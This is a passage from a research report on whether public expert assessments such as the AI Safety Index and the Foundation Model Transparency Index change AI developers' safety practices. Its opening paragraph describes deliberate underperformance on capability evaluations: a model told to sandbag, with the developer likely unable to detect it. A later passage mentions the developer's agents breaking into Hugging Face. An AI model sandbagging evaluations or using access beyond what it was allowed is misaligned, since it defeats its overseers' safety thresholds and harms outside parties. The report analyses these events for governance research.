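The same weakness could affect capability thresholds. Astra's high scores led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, but a future model that deliberately did badly could score below the threshold, leaving the company with no obvious reason to act. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly underperform, the company concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. The framework tells OpenAI to assume a higher level of ability if a model is underperforming on purpose, but OpenAI can only do this if it notices the underperformance.

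## Whether public expert reports change developer practice

OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model partly because its own framework required it to. It is much harder to find a company that changed its practices because outside experts published a report about it. Assessors hope their reports will have this effect. The Future of Life Institute, for example, wants its AI Safety Index to strengthen companies' incentives and close the gap between what they promise and what they do.

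A report can be credited with a change only if the company changed what it does, or at least what it discloses, in a way that matches the report's recommendations. It must also be true that the company would not have made the change anyway because of a law, an incident, a competitor or pressure from its own staff.

A recent example shows how difficult it is to establish whether expert reports change what developers do. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI, in its AI Safety Index, to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use of a model. By September, OpenAI was starting to require safety documentation before it continued its frontier training runs, a change roughly in the direction the Institute had recommended. But OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company would almost certainly have tightened its internal controls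 after that even without the Index.

### How a report could influence a company

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they disclose. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) expected the index to draw attention to companies' practices, so that journalists, customers, investors and policymakers could press for better ones. They also expected it to give companies concrete targets and to help employees who already wanted more openness argue for it.

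There is some evidence that companies care about their reputations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) ranked the five Frontier Model Forum members it scored fourth to eighth out of 13 companies. Wan, Klyman and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a very good one. If so, rankings would mostly affect well-known companies near the bottom. But the five companies also resemble one another in size, legal exposure and commercial secrets, which could produce similar scores even if none of them cared about the ranking.

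Expert reports could plausibly change developer practice through recruitment, because AI researchers can choose between employers and some would rather not work for a company graded F. There is little evidence that this happens. People have said they made career decisions because of Anthropic's safety policy, but that is different from choosing an employer because of a grade. The AI Safety Index includes departures linked to safety concerns in its assessment, but neither index measures whether its scores affect who joins or leaves a company.

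A report can also show that other companies already do what one company calls impractical. In 2024 the average transparency score was 58 out of 100, but 96 of the 100 indicators were each satisfied by at least one developer. The Future of Life Institute used this argument in July 2025, when it told four companies to publish their whistleblowing policies "to match OpenAI's transparency standard".

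Expert reports may influence developers most through lawmakers. According to Wan and colleagues, the first transparency index contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress. One of its leaders, Rishi Bommasani, later helped write the EU's Code of Practice, as did Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. This makes the experts' influence harder to trace, because when companies change their practices to comply with a law, the law will look like a rival explanation for the change even if experts helped shape it.

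### Scores across editions of the AI Safety Index

The first AI Safety Index came out in late 2024. It covered six companies, and Anthropic came first with a C. The three later editions all convert letters to numbers in the same way, so their scores are easier to compare:

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
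| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average of these seven | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |

The average score rose by 0.07 in a year, a very small gain on a scale that runs to 4.3. Anthropic's score barely changed. OpenAI's rose by 0.18 and Google DeepMind's by 0.25, with most of each increase coming between the two 2025 editions.

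Much of the change in scores could be noise, judging by DeepSeek's. Its score rose by 0.65 and then fell by 0.55, although the company had no published framework at any point and got an F for existential safety every time. Its governance grade fell from D+ to F over the year, yet some reviewers in 2026 said there was "not much to evaluate". The Winter 2025 panel gave Chinese companies credit for practices that Chinese law requires, which may explain part of the rise. If a score can move by half a point without an obvious change in conduct, a gain of 0.25 is weak evidence of improvement.

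The panel and the indicators changed too. Only four people reviewed companies for all three of these editions. The institute replaced some of its safety benchmarks in Winter 2025, then added indicators on military use and major safety incidents in Summer 2026. A company could therefore gain or lose points without doing anything differently.

Grades for safety frameworks are more relevant here than the overall scores, and Anthropic's rose from C to C+ to B-. The rise to B- came after Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, a change the same panel strongly criticised. The reviewers evidently liked other aspects of the policy, such as its detail and its provisions for external review, so the better grade does not mean that Anthropic did what they wanted.

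Developers don't always continue a practice that experts have praised. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials of biological risk with human participants. In the next edition of its report, the institute noted that Anthropic's latest round of risk assessment had no such trial.

### What happened to the recommendations of July 2025

Recommendations are better evidence than scores because a reader can check whether a company followed them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute made 19 recommendations to individual companies, which it described as ways to improve "with relatively modest effort", and one to all of them. Here is what happened to some of the more specific ones by mid-2026:

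| Recommendation | Outcome | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish a full whistleblowing policy | Adopted | EU Code, California's SB 53, OpenAI's example |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: do the same | Not adopted, though each gave some details in survey answers | |
| Anthropic: explain how each test relates to a particular risk | Partly adopted, through Risk Reports | A rewrite already under way |
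| xAI: strengthen its draft framework | Final version published in August 2025 | xAI's own overdue promise |
| Z.ai (then Zhipu): publish the framework it promised in Seoul | Not adopted | |
| All companies: publish a concrete plan for controlling human-level or more capable AI | Not adopted, in the 2026 panel's judgement | |

The whistleblowing recommendation is the most informative because four companies got the same advice at the same time and only one followed it. By November 2025, Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon. In March 2026, it posted an updated version that gave employees more ways to report violations and let them ask informally whether something might be a violation.

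The law gave Anthropic other reasons to publish its whistleblowing policy. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns, and the European Code lists publishing a whistleblowing policy as an example of a healthy risk culture. But Google is also subject to SB 53 and signed the Code, and neither the law nor the Index was enough to make it publish its policy. Anthropic may have been more willing to publish such policies, in which case the Index could have affected when it published more than whether it did.

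The quality of a policy also matters, not only whether it is published. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute rated the quality of each company's policy out of 10, using survey answers and public documents. Google's policy, which is mostly private, scored 5.6, compared with 5.7 for Anthropic's and 5.4 for OpenAI's.

Anthropic's Risk Reports, which began in February 2026, do much of what the Index recommended. But in February 2025, five months before the Index made that recommendation, Holden Karnofsky had already begun pushing for the policy rewrite that introduced the reports. The Index probably didn't prompt them, unless the idea for the reports came late in that process.

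xAI's case is weaker still. It published its final framework about a month after the Index came out, but it had promised one for May. Nor did the new text impress the reviewers much. They gave xAI a D+ for its framework both before and after, then a D in 2026.

The Index's recommendation to Z.ai should have been easy to follow, since it was only to keep a promise the company had already made. Z.ai answered the institute's survey for each of these editions, so it must have known about the recommendation. It still had no published framework in mid-2026.

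### How the transparency scores rose and fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers stronger evidence of influence, at least over disclosure. Its first edition, in October 2023, scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its model. The average score was 37, and it rose to 58 in the second edition seven months later. All eight developers that appeared in both editions improved, by 19 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, while OpenAI gained one.

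Both rounds used the same indicators, but the method changed. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, so part of the rise could have come from public information that the first search had missed. Bommasani and colleagues therefore counted the indicators on which companies disclosed information that had not been public before, and found an average of 16.6 per company. Companies revealed most of this information in reports they wrote for the index, so the index most likely prompted them to disclose it.

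However, companies can earn points by disclosing a practice without changing it. Several did so by clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data, which is useful to know but did not improve anyone's working conditions.

The average fell to 41 in 2025, but this is not clear evidence that companies became less open, because only nine of the 100 indicators had stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and altered the other 36, often to make them stricter. They also scored a different group of companies, including Chinese ones for the first time. Six companies that they compared with the year before lost an average of 15.5 points, ranging from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, but it is unknown how much of that came from the harder indicators.

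Other signs of retreat don't depend on the indicators. The researchers approached 23 companies in 2025, up from 19, but only seven submitted reports, down from 14. Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among those that stopped submitting them. In 2024, AI21 Labs published figures for the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not do so for its 2025 model. Any pressure the index created in 2024 was not enough to keep some companies taking part when the questions became more demanding.

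Companies appear to be disclosing more about how they protect model weights, which bears directly on safety frameworks. In the study of the White House commitments, 11 of 16 companies had disclosed nothing on this that met the study's standard by the end of 2024. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 disclosed their measures against theft, and Wan and colleagues credit their own project with prompting some of these disclosures. The improvement may be smaller than it looks because the two studies covered different companies and applied different standards. Still, the results suggest that companies can say more about security when asked specific questions.

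### Direct traces

Companies that answer the Future of Life Institute's survey are certainly responding to its Index, because the survey exists only for the Index. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai answered in Summer 2025, three of seven companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them that winter. The institute then urged Meta to take part, and Meta did so in 2026. But xAI stopped answering, so the total stayed at five while the Index grew from eight companies to nine.

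The public learned things from some of the answers that it would not otherwise have known. OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Meta said it was developing a way for staff to report violations of its framework anonymously. These disclosures are valuable even if the Index changes nothing else, because journalists and legislators can follow them up.

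Meta's response also shows the limits of this influence. In the same edition, the institute had urged Meta to sign the European Code of Practice, and it still declined. Answering a survey takes a few days of staff time, while signing the Code would have brought continuing obligations.

Anthropic's version 3.1 is a rare case of a company saying that outside comments led it to edit its framework. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic says readers then pointed out two areas where the language could be clearer, and it revised both on 2 April. The edits concerned what it means to double the rate of AI progress and the company's freedom to pause development.

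This case meets the test for influence better than almost any other in the public record, but the influence was small. Anthropic said that neither edit significantly changed the policy. The readers had pointed out unclear wording, and Anthropic decided how to fix it. They were also commenting informally on a new text, not publishing an expert assessment.

Version 3.2, four weeks later, made a more important change by letting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Critics had been asking for more independent oversight, and the Winter 2025 Index had recommended that Anthropic use credibly independent evaluators. Anthropic's public log describes the change but not what prompted it, so the critics may or may not have influenced it.

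The influence of outside reviewers with private access is easier to see. Anthropic, for example, corrected its risk reports after METR criticised them. Those reviewers could discuss particular passages with the people who wrote them, which people who produce public scorecards usually can't do.

### What companies say about the reports

No major developer appears to have publicly credited the AI Safety Index with a change to its framework. Companies have been more willing to explain why they disagree or won't take part. Mistral says the Index penalises open models, and its chief executive has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". When the transparency researchers invited companies to submit reports in 2025, one replied that it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for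 companies that sell to businesses. The third objection is odd because the three highest scorers that year all sell mainly to businesses.

A company's silence about a report is weak evidence that the report had no effect. A company that credits a critic admits that the critic was right, and may invite further demands. Its lawyers might also prefer not to put on record that the company knew about a weakness before fixing it.

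Several developers provided reviewers for the International AI Safety Report, but none appears to have said that the report's findings led it to change its framework. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it gives companies little to adopt. It would have to influence frameworks through governments, or through company staff who read it and changed their minds, and a framework would show little evidence of either.

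### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have studied ratings for much longer in other fields, and some of their studies are designed to account for other possible causes of change. The closest comparison is with facial recognition. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. Raji and Buolamwini then retested the three systems, along with two from Amazon and Kairos that the first study had not covered. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii had greatly reduced the disparities, while the Amazon and Kairos systems had disparities similar to those found in the first study.

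In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini reported that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. The rates at Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, were 31.4% and 22.5%. All five companies faced the same general concern about biased AI, so public criticism of the three is a likely explanation for the difference, but five companies are too few to rule out other explanations.

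Chatterji and Toffel studied a much larger group in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010). An agency had extended its environmental ratings to many more American companies, which let them compare firms with and without ratings. Companies that got poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than others did. The effect was concentrated in highly regulated industries and among companies that could improve cheaply. In *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (2015), Sharkey and Bromley found that rated companies tended to reduce toxic emissions more when more of their peers were also rated.

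Research on restaurant hygiene grades shows the risk of accepting such findings too quickly. Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to display letter grades in 1998, and an influential study by Jin and Leslie (2003) found that this cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the evidence and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began. Admissions then fell back in neighbouring counties as well, including those that had not changed their grading, which suggests that the apparent effect of the grades was largely due to the end of the outbreak.

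Interviews can help explain how a rating influences a company because they can reveal motives that never appear in public documents. Kogen (2022) studied a 2018 index that ranked 26 technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. She reviewed the index's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clear influence. But employees and campaigners may both overestimate the importance of a project they spent time on.

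Some of these findings probably apply to AI developers. If companies respond mainly where improvement is easy, reports should have more effect on whistleblowing policies and survey answers than on promises to pause, which is roughly what has happened. The finding about regulated industries suggests that reports could also become more effective as the laws in California, New York and Europe take effect.

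The measurements transfer less well to AI safety. Outsiders can retest a facial recognition system, and US law requires many factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not anyone rates them. No equivalent measure exists for how safely a company handles a dangerous model, so researchers who want to know whether the Index changes companies' behavior have to rely largely on documents written by the companies it grades.

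### Laws, incidents, competitors and staff

Legal deadlines are the main alternative explanation for recent improvements in frameworks. The Future of Life Institute itself says that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The content of some changes also suggests that the law influenced them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, soon after the European Code named it as a risk that signatories must address. Wan and colleagues treat this as evidence that the Code affected what companies disclose.

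Incidents and scandals can change practice much faster than a grade can. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after journalists revealed that the company had used very restrictive non-disparagement agreements. The Hugging Face incident was also a major reason for its pause in training in 2026. In both cases, the company had a specific, embarrassing failure to address, while a grade such as a C+ doesn't identify a particular problem for managers to fix.

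The effects of personnel changes are harder to separate from those of reports. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the 2026 Index, answered the survey for the first time and began to address loss of control. But it had also reorganised its AI leadership in 2025, and the reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to extreme risks afterwards. The new managers may have cared more about the Index, or they may have wanted these changes regardless of it.

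Competition mostly pushes companies away from what reviewers recommend. Reviewers have asked for firm commitments to pause, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened theirs. Repeated criticism from experts was not enough to protect the commitment they cared about most. The reports may still have had some effect, since companies might have weakened other promises too if nobody had been watching.

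### Writing to please the grader

A company can also respond to a report by improving its documents and little else. This is most tempting when the assessor publishes its criteria, as a fair assessor should. The 2023 transparency index gave a point for any clear description of a model's capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation". The researchers later decided that such disclosures weren't useful and asked instead which abilities the company had specifically trained for.

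Companies can also raise their scores by engaging with graders. In 2025 the transparency researchers sent each company its provisional scores and invited a response. The discussions that followed raised scores by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points. Many of these gains were legitimate, because companies corrected mistakes or published new information. But a company with staff available for this will tend to score better than an equally open company without them.

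A company's conduct can differ greatly from its whistleblowing policy. Meta's policy received a reasonable 4.7 out of 10 for quality in the 2026 Index, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. Anthropic's policy received full marks for its AI safety provisions but zero for measures that would show whether the system worked, such as regular statistics on reports and retaliation. The Future of Life Institute grades companies' track records separately from their policies, so it can catch conduct like Meta's that the text alone wouldn't reveal.

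Some of what companies add to their frameworks to score better in outside assessments is harmless or even useful. If a company adds a clear promise only to earn a point, employees and journalists can still quote it later, and SB 53 may require the company to keep it if it appears in the framework the law requires.

### A study that could measure the effect

No study appears to have isolated the effect of public expert reports on frontier AI developers' safety frameworks. The Index covers only five of the twelve companies that METR counted as having published a framework, so researchers could compare how those five and the other seven revise theirs. But even if the five improved faster, the grades might not be the cause. The institute chooses companies largely because they have the most capable models, and those companies also attract the most attention from regulators, journalists and their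 own employees.

An experiment could avoid this problem by randomising recommendations instead of companies. An assessor could write 20 recommendations for each of 12 companies, publish a random half of each list and withhold the rest for a year. Reviewers who did not know which recommendations were public would then check which ones each company had adopted. Laws, incidents and new managers would affect both halves about equally, so any substantial difference in adoption would probably come from publication.

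To use invented figures, suppose companies adopted 30 of the 120 published recommendations and 12 of the 120 unpublished ones:

30 ÷ 120 = 25%

12 ÷ 120 = 10%

The effect would be 15 percentage points. With this many recommendations, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 points, so the study could detect a 15-point effect. There should be enough recommendations, since SaferAI's 2025 study suggested improvements for 65 criteria at each of 12 companies.

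The assessor would have to leave out urgent problems, because it would be indefensible to withhold a warning about a serious flaw for an experiment. The published and unpublished halves could also affect each other. If a company followed published advice to appoint a risk officer, that officer might then introduce several of the unpublished recommendations, which would make publication look less effective than it was. And if the reviewers could see only public documents, the experiment would measure only whether reports change what companies write. Embedded assessors, or someone else with inside access, would need to check the same list to find out whether reports also change what companies do.
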